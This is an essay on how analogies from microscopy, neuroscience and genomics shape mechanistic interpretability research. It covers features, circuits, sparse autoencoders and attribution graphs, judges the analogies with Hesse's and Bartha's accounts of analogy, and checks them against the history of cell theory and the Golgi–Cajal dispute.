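# Analogies from neuroscience and genomics in the study of artificial neural networks

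## What is being compared, and how an analogy works as an argument

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. Neural networks write text, recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins. Developers design the training process that produces a network, but not its inner workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

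Researchers who study artificial neural networks borrow heavily from biology. They call a network's computing elements neurons, speak of circuits, and compare their tools to microscopes and their networks to brains, organisms or genomes. Some of these borrowings are only names, but others are used to argue that what holds for living tissue, or what happened in the history of biology, should be expected of artificial networks too.

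### Artificial neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on whatever exceeds a threshold. Take an invented neuron that detects cars in photographs. Its inputs come from three earlier neurons, which respond to wheels, windows and fur, and its weights for them are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9. Its threshold is 1. On a photograph of a car the wheel neuron gives 2, the window neuron 1 and the fur neuron 0, so the sum is

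(0.6 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (−0.9 × 0) = 1.7

which exceeds the threshold by 0.7, and the neuron's output is 0.7. If a large dog sits in front of the car and the fur neuron gives 2, the sum drops to −0.1 and the output is zero. The example is only slightly fanciful. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a car detector in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 that looks for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

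The numbers 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9 stay the same for every photograph. The numbers 2, 1, 0 and 0.7 are activations, the values that parts of the network take on a given input, and they change from one photograph to the next. This difference matters for the comparisons with biology because a living body also has several things that persist and several that fluctuate.

Artificial neural networks have layers of neurons, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. In image networks, the early layers respond to edges and curves, and later layers respond to features such as floppy ears and wheels. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are adjustable numbers also called parameters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, which start out random. During training,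 the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts every parameter to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Researchers know this procedure exactly, but they still have to discover what structure it produces inside the network.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it, so later layers receive the original contents plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of one of the company's own models, describes two kinds of layer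 that add to it. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons like the car detector and work on one position at a time. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. If the text reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the next word depends on "Dallas", and only attention can bring what the model has computed at that position to the end of the sentence.

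### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of a layer's activations, though it may correspond to a single neuron. The direction gives each neuron a fixed weight, and the feature's value is the weighted sum of the activations. If neuron A has weight 0.8 and activation 1, and neuron B has weight 0.6 and activation 2, the feature's value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.

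Recipes are necessary because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make the weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

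A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections among them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, simple curve detectors feed more elaborate ones, exciting those with a similar orientation and inhibiting those with the opposite orientation. The positive weights between matching detectors are themselves arranged along a curve.

To find features that no single neuron carries, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

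a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here a is the layer's list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so almost all the f values are zero on any one input. A researcher then collects the inputs on which a given f is high and labels the entry, for example "Texas".

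An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas sentence, features for Dallas influence features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" influence features that promote the word "Austin". They computed the graph on a substitute model that replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million features learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by intervening on that model.

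The two main forms of intervention are ablation and steering. Ablation switches off part of the network to see what changes, and its counterpart in neuroscience is a lesion. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features by pushing them below zero, which goes further than switching them off, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering pushes activations along a chosen direction to change behaviour, and researchers often compare it with stimulating nerve cells. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and put California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's blog post about a conference that year, describes a better-known case from 2024, in which Anthropic turned up the activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model Claude. The model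 then brought every conversation round to the bridge.

### Nerve cells, genes and their connections

A nerve cell receives signals from other nerve cells, mostly through its branches, and sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre when the combined input pushes its voltage past a threshold. Nerve cells pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and their strength changes with experience. The weighted sum above resembles this process because the inventors of artificial neurons took the idea from the brain.

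A connectome is a complete map of the connections among nerve cells in a brain or part of one. Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In* and a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that such a map alone would leave out the weights, which are whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA, usually as the instructions for making a protein, and the genome is an organism's complete DNA. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same person have practically the same genome, but they differ because different genes are active in them. Gene regulation is the processes that determine which genes a cell uses, when, and how much. Many genes carry the instructions for proteins that switch other genes on or off, so biologists can also draw regulation as a network, with genes as the nodes.

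### Hesse's account of analogy

Philosophers usually judge comparisons of this sort by starting with the work of Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science who wrote on models and analogies in the 1960s. She listed the properties of the familiar system (the source) in one column and those of the less familiar system (the target) in another. The entries fall into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing a gas to a box of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of known likenesses, such as mass, which both balls and molecules have. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of possible likenesses that nobody has yet tested, such as whether molecules scatter off one another as balls of a certain size would.

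Research focuses on the neutral entries and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, ideally moves each into one of the other two groups. Bohr's planetary model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the possible similarities that had not been tested turned out to be differences for atoms with more than one electron.

The known likenesses between a brain and an artificial network include simple units that combine many weighted inputs, connections that change with experience and, in vision, detectors for curves. One known difference is that a researcher can rerun an artificial network on the same input and get exactly the same activations, while a nerve cell tires, changes and eventually dies. It is not yet known whether an artificial network has natural parts, as tissue has cells, or whether switching a part off reveals what it was for, so both points are neutral.

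Counting the likenesses between two things does not show whether an analogy between them is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Hesse therefore required that the known likenesses be causally linked, in the source, to the property being transferred. She also ruled out analogies in which the target lacks an essential property of the source. On her view, the comparison of heat with a fluid became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

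Her causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and argued that lightning might also be drawn to metal points. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points, but the argument still gave him good reason to do the experiment. Paul Bartha (2010) offers a looser test. The source must show a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the property in question, and nothing known about the target may rule out the same connection there. Because the test applies to one inference at a time, the same comparison can support one conclusion but not another.

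An analogy that passes can suggest a hypothesis that nobody would otherwise have thought to test, and can lend it some plausibility before the test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and trials in animals and then in people confirmed this. Philosophers disagree about how much support such a likeness gives on its own. Hesse thought that an analogy based on shared properties could raise the probability of a hypothesis. Bartha replies that the investigator already knows of the likeness, so pointing to it adds no new evidence. In his view, it can at most justify giving the hypothesis a starting probability that is more than negligible.

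The last use of an analogy is to justify a research strategy, and a bad analogy can misdirect research for a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched spectral lines for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines without harmonics. That programme ran into facts that did not fit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers collect and arrange their data to suit it.

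### Rival pairings

An analogy can compare two sciences instead of a brain and a network. Olah and colleagues compare their work with early microscopy to draw a conclusion about how researchers should work. When an analogy compares physical systems, someone still has to decide which parts correspond. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a sameness of relations among elements that may themselves be quite different, which leaves plenty of room for choice in matching the parts.

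Most of the pairings in the table come from Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note that he said he might not stand by on further thought. The pairing of features with cells comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who caution against taking it too literally. The pairing with nerve-cell responses is the basis for the experiments in *Zoom In*.

| Pairing | Likeness behind it | What it suggests | Where it strains |
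|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as synapses | Both set how strongly one unit affects another, and learning changes both | Whoever has the weights has more than a connectome | Synapses keep changing while the brain works; weights normally stay fixed in use |
| Weights as genome | Many cells share one DNA; many positions in a network can share one set of weights | The weights are compact instructions, and their effects need separate study | Engineers impose much of the sharing in image networks; evolution found its own |
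| Weights as an organism's body | Both show structure at large and small scales | Dissect, describe and compare "tissues" | Olah himself puts a question mark after it |
| Network as gene-regulation network | Both are graphs of excitation and inhibition | Look for recurring wiring patterns | Biologists' methods assume few connections; weights link almost everything |
| Artificial neurons as genes | One gene can have several unrelated effects; one neuron can respond to several unrelated things | Expect parts without a single function | The gene's variety lies in its effects, the neuron's in what sets it off |
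| Features as cells | Both may be basic building blocks | Find the units and catalogue them | A cell has a boundary; "feature" has no settled definition |
| Features as genes | Training keeps what reduces error, as selection keeps what aids survival | Watch features compete during training | Training adjusts one network; selection needs a population |
| Features as species | Similar features compete for one role | Expect the stock of features to vary with the network's size and training goal | Larger ecosystems do not reliably hold more specialised species |
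| Features as nerve-cell responses | Units in both fire for curves at a particular angle | Use the tests of visual neuroscience | A feature may be spread over many neurons |

Comparing a model's weights to synapses or to a genome can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a laboratory has every weight of a language model on disk and wants to know how close it is to understanding the model. If the weights are like synapses, the laboratory already has the kind of data that brain mappers want but cannot get, and the remaining work looks manageable. If they are like a genome, most of the work remains, because a DNA sequence does not by itself show which genes are active in a liver.

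A genome sequence alone does not determine gene activity, which also depends on the cell's surroundings and history. In an artificial network, the weights and the input together determine every activation, and a researcher can record them all, so by Bartha's test this reason for pessimism does not transfer. The optimistic reading also has a gap. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every nerve cell, but says that all these numbers still do not amount to an explanation.

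How one interprets a neuron that responds to both cats and cars also depends on the analogy. Someone who expects cell-like building blocks will conclude that the neuron is the wrong unit and look for a better one, which is roughly how the field came to sparse autoencoders. To someone who thinks of neurons as genes, a part with several unrelated roles is ordinary, and there may be no cleaner unit to find. The analogy also affects how one interprets changes that come with network size. Olah noticed that some large image networks replace one general detector for the boundary between coarse and fine texture with several more specialised ones. This is a nuisance for someone cataloguing cells, but someone who compares the detectors to species would expect it.

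The source of an analogy also does not have to be biological. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which an engineer can translate back into readable steps. *Interpretability Through Two Lenses*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the biological framing has led researchers to compile ever longer lists of features and circuits, and that a physicist would look instead for a few quantities that summarise the whole network, as temperature and pressure do for a gas.

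Researchers' views on the biological comparisons fall into roughly four camps. Some think interpretability is where biology was when the first microscopists drew what they saw, and want patient description before theory. Others point out that a researcher can read and alter every number in an artificial network, and expect to understand networks sooner than brains or genomes. A third group would keep biology's methods, especially its experimental controls, but drop the claim that networks resemble living things. The fourth group notes that neuroscientists have mapped and probed brains for decades without being able to explain how they work, and expects the same tools to fall short on artificial networks.

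## The view that interpretability is at the stage of early microscopy

The comparison with the first microscopists comes from *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues described the car detector in InceptionV1. Most interpretability researchers then looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah's group wanted to study single neurons and even single weights instead, and to spend thousands of hours tracing the connections among them. They defended this plan with findings about InceptionV1 and an argument from the history of science.

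### New instruments and three claims

Olah and colleagues begin with cases in which a new way of seeing led to a new science. Microscopes let people see cells, which led to cell biology. X-ray crystallography, which infers the arrangement of atoms in a substance from the way it scatters X-rays, did the same for DNA and molecular biology. Their other examples are atomic theory, subatomic particles and neuroscience. They argue that each advance changed what scientists studied as well as how precisely they studied it, so cell biology, for example, is not just more careful zoology. New visualisations of artificial neurons had begun to show structure inside networks, so they asked whether deep learning had reached a similar, if more modest, turning point.

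Their model for what to do at such a point is Theodor Schwann, a German physiologist who published an early version of cell theory in 1839. Many biology textbooks reduce his theory to three claims, in a summary whose origin Olah's group could not trace. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things. He also held that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely out of material that is not cellular, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the last was badly wrong. Olah's group conclude that a strong, clear claim can be worth making even if it may prove false, and they offer three of their own:

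1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the space of activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks (universality).

They call all three claims speculative, and they mean them both as facts about networks and as advice on how to study networks. If most of a network's computation did not run through features, the factual claim would be false, but looking for features could still be useful. A critic of the first claim therefore has to establish which version its defenders hold.

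"Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal but explains why the question matters. If every species had cells with completely different internal parts, there would be little point in studying cells in general, and biologists would concentrate on a few important species. If universality is mostly false, the essay argues, interpretability researchers will likewise have to choose a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

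### Kuhn and the standard of natural science

Olah's group noticed that some interpretability researchers worried outsiders considered their work too qualitative to be scientific. The group replies that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665), which contained the first picture of a cell, changed biology through descriptions and drawings.

Olah and colleagues explain the anxiety using the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used the word paradigm for the shared achievements from which a scientific community learns what to study, how to study it and what counts as a good result. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue over fundamentals. One of his examples is research on electricity in the early eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter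 had a different view of what electricity was. Olah and colleagues think interpretability is in the same position, because researchers don't agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

Researchers had proposed two ways of judging interpretability methods. Those from machine learning wanted a benchmark to score the methods, and those from human-computer interaction wanted studies of how well the methods help users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, not whether its findings are true. Olah's group prefer the standard of natural science, in which a researcher studies the network as a biologist studies an organism and makes claims that an observation could prove wrong.

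Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, but easier about a small circuit, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The invented car detector described earlier gave no output when a large dog stood in front of the car. Suppose a researcher claims that the fur weight alone is responsible. The test is to set that weight to zero and show the detector the same photograph:

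(0.6 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × 2) = 1.7

The output should now be 0.7, as it was without the dog. If the detector stays silent, the explanation is wrong.

In a larger, real example from InceptionV1, the network keeps two mirrored pathways over several layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. This surprised the researchers, who thought the network could have looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They inferred the circuit from the weights and left the test of editing those weights to a later article, so the essay does not fully apply its own standard to its most elaborate example.

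Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rigour limits scope, since a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the model's behaviour. They expect that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits, but they do not show that this is possible.

Kuhn's history is also less encouraging than their use of it may suggest. He did not think that every field without a paradigm would eventually get one. He left open whether parts of the social sciences had ever acquired one, and said that reaching a firm consensus was extraordinarily hard. One would expect a lack of agreement in a young science, but also in a field that has chosen the wrong objects to study.

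### The microscope and the organism since 2020

The comparison began with work on image networks and continued in work on language models. In March 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published an essay in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* on why qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. A year later, Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, put "biology" in the title of their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compare training with evolution because both are simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms. They still call interpretability a pre-paradigmatic field in search of the right abstractions, and they think the best test of a method, as of a microscope, is what researchers discover with it.

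*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the goal as an "AI microscope" and the findings as "AI biology". One of these findings supports the comparison. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, expecting it to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end. Instead they found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were already active before the second line began. When they removed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

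This is close to the standard set out in 2020. The claim concerned one small mechanism, the intervention could have failed, and the result contradicted what the researchers had expected. The intervention changed the final word only when Lindsey and colleagues applied it at the line break, where the planning features were active. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their tool sometimes misses the plan.

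Attribution graphs are a severely limited instrument. They gave Lindsey's group satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the group describes its published cases as a biased sample of successes. Anthropic says some of the mechanisms its researchers see may be artefacts of the method, and that understanding a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human work.

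By 2026 journalists had extended the analogy from microscopy to whole organisms. That January, MIT Technology Review reported on researchers who study language models as if they were unfamiliar organisms. Jeffrey's summary of the report, *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, says the researchers observe behaviour, trace internal signals and map functional regions without assuming a tidy underlying logic. In one experiment, a model used different internal mechanisms for correct and incorrect factual statements. It did not seem to check "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" against a single picture of the world, which may help explain why models contradict themselves.

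The phrase in Jeffrey's summary that models are grown rather than built comes from Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, made the same point to Quanta Magazine by comparing a model to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. This argument differs from the one in *Zoom In*. That nobody designed a network's mechanisms is a good reason to study them by experiment, but not to expect that they consist of units or that present tools are good enough to find them.

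### From Hooke to Schwann

The history of the microscope supports some of what Olah and colleagues take from it, but it is slower and less orderly than their short account. They write that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Hooke published *Micrographia*. The dates are about right, since compound microscopes, which use two or more lenses in a row, came into use in the early seventeenth century and Hooke's book appeared in 1665. But "languished" is too strong. In 1625 members of the Accademia dei Lincei, a scientific society in Rome, published magnified drawings of bees. In 1661 the Italian anatomist Marcello Malpighi reported seeing capillaries in the lungs of frogs, the missing links between arteries and veins that William Harvey's earlier theory of the circulation of the blood required.

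Hooke was also less of a turning point than he appears in the essay. In the decades after his book came out in 1665, a few people made remarkable discoveries with the microscope. The best known was Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant who ground tiny single lenses and used them to look at pond water, blood and scrapings from his own teeth. In 1676 he described living things so small that members of the Royal Society had trouble believing him until Hooke repeated the observation the next year. But Leeuwenhoek kept his best methods to himself, and by 1692 the microscope was neglected again. Hooke complained that year that Leeuwenhoek was almost the only person still doing serious work with it, and that everyone else used it for amusement.

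Hooke named cells, but he did not propose that living things consist of them. He looked at thin slices of cork, which is dead tissue, and saw rows of empty compartments that reminded him of a honeycomb. They helped him explain why cork is light and springy. Nehemiah Grew, who published detailed studies of plants in the 1670s and 1680s, saw the same compartments and compared plant tissue to lace, in which the threads are the material and the holes are only gaps between them. The drawings showed cells, but people who looked at them did not recognize the cells as the units that make up the tissue.

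Poor lenses explain part of the delay. Glass bends blue light more than red, so a simple lens surrounds the image with coloured fringes, and a compound microscope magnifies the fringes along with the object. In the early nineteenth century, opticians reduced the fringes by combining lenses made of different kinds of glass. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister, an English amateur optician, worked out how to use several of these combined lenses together without adding new distortions.

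Before these improvements, some microscopists had misidentified the basic unit of animal tissue. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that animal tissues consisted of small globules, all of the same size. Others had also seen globules. In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin examined the same kinds of tissue with a better microscope and could not find them. Many of the globules had probably been optical effects, which would explain why they looked so alike in different tissues. This episode may be the most useful part of the history for interpretability, though *Zoom In* does not mention it. A uniform building block that appears everywhere may be a property of the tissue or of the instrument. The same uncertainty applies to sparse autoencoders, which return features from whatever activations a researcher gives them.

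Cell theory came soon after the better lenses. The Scottish botanist Robert Brown drew attention to the cell nucleus in 1831. Matthias Schleiden, a German botanist, argued in 1838 that plants consist of cells and that each new cell forms around a nucleus. Schwann later recalled that when Schleiden described these nuclei to him over dinner, he recognised them from his own work on animal tissue. He could use the nucleus to identify animal cells, which vary greatly in shape and often have no visible wall. Schwann published his theory in 1839, 174 years after *Micrographia*.

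Schwann's mistake itself came from an analogy. He wanted to explain life without a special vital force, and crystals were a familiar case of ordered structures that grow by physical causes alone. He proposed that a nucleus forms in a structureless fluid and that the rest of the cell forms around it in layers. He knew that crystals are solid and grow at the surface, whereas cells are hollow and take in material from outside. In Hesse's terms, he explained away this known difference by suggesting that a substance able to soak up fluid might crystallise in the form of cells.

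Evidence against him already existed. Hugo von Mohl, another German botanist, had described cells dividing in algae in 1835. Robert Remak, an embryologist in Berlin, then studied developing animal embryos and argued in 1852 that all animal cells come from the division of earlier cells. Rudolf Virchow, a German pathologist, made the principle famous later in the 1850s. The correction mattered in medicine because many doctors had believed that tumours could form from fluid leaked from the blood, and they now had to trace them to the patient's own cells.

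This episode favours Olah and colleagues. Schwann's claim was definite enough for Remak to test, and biologists replaced it within about twenty years without giving up the rest of the theory. But they accepted Schwann's correct claims because he had compared many tissues and other researchers could find nuclei in the same places, not because he had been bold.

The 174 years between Hooke and Schwann are harder to interpret, because the essay takes a lesson from each and treats both as belonging to the same stage. If interpretability is where Hooke was, its pictures may be accurate while its ideas about the basic units are still far off. If it is where Schwann was, its instruments must already be good enough to identify those units reliably. The limits that Anthropic's own researchers report make the second position hard to defend for language models. The globules of 1823 suggest that researchers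 between these two stages can misidentify the basic units.

The length of microscopy's delay does not carry over directly to interpretability. Microscopists had to wait for better glass, and Leeuwenhoek died without revealing his secret methods, whereas other laboratories can copy an interpretability method's software as soon as its developers release it. But better tools may not make up for the lack of a suitable concept. Grew could already see plant cells clearly in the 1670s, so better lenses alone would not have given him cell theory. Similarly, faster computers may not give interpretability researchers the right abstractions.

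A long delay would also do more harm in interpretability than it did in microscopy, because the networks being studied change. Cork had the same structure in 1839 as in 1665, so Schwann's generation could build on what Hooke had drawn. Olah's group studied InceptionV1, an image network, in 2020, but by 2025 he and his colleagues at Anthropic were studying a language model with attention layers, which InceptionV1 does not have. How much of the earlier work still applies after such a change depends on universality, the least supported of the three claims.

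### Golgi and Cajal

Neuroscience is on the list of sciences that began by zooming in, but its founding dispute shows that researchers can settle little with an instrument alone. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi discovered that treating brain tissue with potassium dichromate and then silver nitrate turned a few nerve cells black, down to their finest branches, and left the rest almost invisible. This let people see the shape of a whole nerve cell for the first time. If the stain had coloured every cell, they would have seen a solid tangle.

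Golgi concluded that the long fibres of nerve cells merged into one continuous net. This fit his belief that the brain works as a whole, without separate places for its functions. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal learned of the stain in 1887, improved it and applied it to embryos and very young animals, in which many fibres still lack the fatty sheath that obstructs the stain. He saw fibres that ended close to other cells without joining them, and concluded that each nerve cell is a separate unit. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's theory.

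Neither man could have settled the question with a light microscope, which cannot separate points closer together than about 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The gap between two nerve cells at a typical synapse is only about 20 nanometres wide, so contact and fusion looked the same. In the 1950s biologists used electron microscopes, which can resolve much smaller distances, and saw that each cell has its own complete membrane, with a gap between neighbouring cells. Later work found exceptions. Tiny channels connect some nerve cells directly, and in 2023 biologists reported that part of the nervous system of a comb jelly, a marine animal, is a fused net.

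Most neuroscientists had sided with Cajal long before the 1950s, partly because of evidence obtained without Golgi's stain. Wilhelm His, a Swiss anatomist, had watched nerve fibres in embryos grow out of individual cells. Auguste Forel, a Swiss psychiatrist, had found that when he damaged nerve fibres in animals, their cells wasted away while neighbouring cells survived, which would be surprising in a continuous net.

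Golgi had a theory and used it to fill in what the microscope could not show him, so the dispute is a poor example of the danger of using instruments without a theory, though people often cite it as one. Filling in gaps this way is most dangerous just below the limit of what an instrument can resolve, where two theories predict the same picture. Interpretability researchers have this problem whenever a list of features would look the same whether the features were natural units of the network or just a convenient way of dividing it up. A longer list would not help them decide which is true. Like His and Forel, they need a different kind of evidence, which could come from watching a network during training or from altering it.

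### Instruments that founded no science

Olah and colleagues name only successes, five cases in which zooming in led to a new science. To judge how often this happens when a new tool seems to reveal a new level of detail, one would also have to count the failures, which few people remember. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays and detected by slight changes in the brightness of a spark. Other scientists published confirmations. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited the laboratory, secretly removed an essential prism in the dark, and found that the observers still reported the same readings. Kirlian photography, which records an electrical discharge around an object on film, attracted people who believed it showed a life force. The glow depends largely on moisture, and no science of life forces followed.

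The successes do not all fit the pattern either, because in two cases much of what the essay credits to a closer view came from theory. Chemists adopted atomic theory in the nineteenth century because it explained the proportions in which substances combine, long before any instrument could show an atom. The X-ray pictures of DNA showed a pattern of spots, and James Watson and Francis Crick needed chemical data and a good deal of model building to infer the double helix from it.

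The history does not show a dependable connection between having a tool that reveals new detail and founding a science, so by Bartha's test it does not justify an estimate of how likely interpretability is to become a science.

Defenders can reply that Olah and colleagues never made such a forecast, since they put the turning point as a question and labelled their claims speculative. On this reading, they were answering people who think that drawings and case studies cannot be real science, and a single counterexample is enough to refute that view. Cell biology is one, no matter how many other instruments failed to produce a new science. The reply shows that qualitative work can found a science, which justifies some patience with work of that kind, but it does not show how much patience or when to give up. To decide that, a funder or a laboratory has to look at how well the claims about small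 circuits hold up when tested.

Patience is also harder to recommend for interpretability than for early microscopy, because the results are needed more urgently. Nothing urgent depended on whether Hooke's successors understood cork, but Anthropic wants to use its microscope to check whether AI systems are aligned with human values, and it says these systems are already being put to increasingly important uses.

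## The view that full access makes artificial networks easier to map than brains or genomes

People who expect interpretability to advance faster than early microscopy did usually point to how much researchers can see and change in an artificial network. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists six advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience, a field he says he knows little about. He thinks researchers should exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible", because brilliant neuroscientists have worked for decades and have only begun to understand the brain. He wrote the list in 2021, mostly with image networks in mind, and parts of it fit language models less well.

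### Olah's six advantages

Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of nerve cells, have limited control over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. Interpretability researchers often record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images. These recordings contain no noise, and researchers can go back to exactly the same neurons if a recording is inadequate.

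This still holds for any language model whose weights a researcher has, although the recordings become very large. Storing the activations of every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens of text takes more than 130 terabytes, according to joint findings that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published in 2025. The recordings are also harder to interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that the company found the vast majority of neurons in language models to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts.

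Olah's second advantage is that researchers have the weights as well as the connections. He argues that, in principle, they can read an algorithm directly off the weights. This is harder in language models, partly because of superposition and partly because attention layers determine which positions exchange information separately for each text, so the weights alone do not show what route a piece of information will take. Outsiders also cannot study the weights of most leading commercial models, because the developers keep them private.

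The third advantage applies mainly to image networks. Many of these repeat each detector across the whole image with identical weights. A curve detector repeated across a grid of 100 by 100 places has 10,000 copies, but a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah says that this repetition often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He estimates that early InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons, on a generous definition of "early". By comparison, V1, the first area of the human cerebral cortex to process vision, has about 150 million nerve cells.

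These two figures exaggerate the difference, because Olah counts repeated neurons only once in the artificial network but counts every cell in V1. If each of the 1,000 distinct neurons had 10,000 copies, the total would be ten million, and V1 would have 15 times as many cells rather than 150,000 times as many. V1 also contains many cells that do similar jobs for different parts of the visual field. Even so, the repetition in artificial networks saves a great deal of work, because engineers can guarantee that the copies are identical, a guarantee neuroscientists don't have for similar cells in V1.

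Transformers share weights too, since they apply the same neurons at every position in a text, but they still have far more distinct parts than a team could inspect by hand. The substitute model that Lindsey's group built has 30 million features, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 57 years of working nonstop. Researchers therefore have another language model label features based on the passages that activate them.

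Olah's fourth advantage is a way to find out what a neuron detects. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something that often appears near dogs. In an image network, a researcher can start with random noise and gradually adjust the pixels so that the neuron responds more strongly. Anything in the resulting picture is there because it increased the response. If the picture shows a complete head, the neuron detects heads, and if it shows a lone eye, the neuron probably detects eyes. Olah adds a caveat about the constraints that researchers impose to get recognisable pictures.

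This technique is hard to apply to language, because a word cannot change by one per cent as a pixel can. Researchers who label a feature from the passages that activate it are again at risk of confusing a cause with something that accompanies it. Anthropic's researchers once thought a feature stood for sums ending in 5, because those answers followed in the text, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

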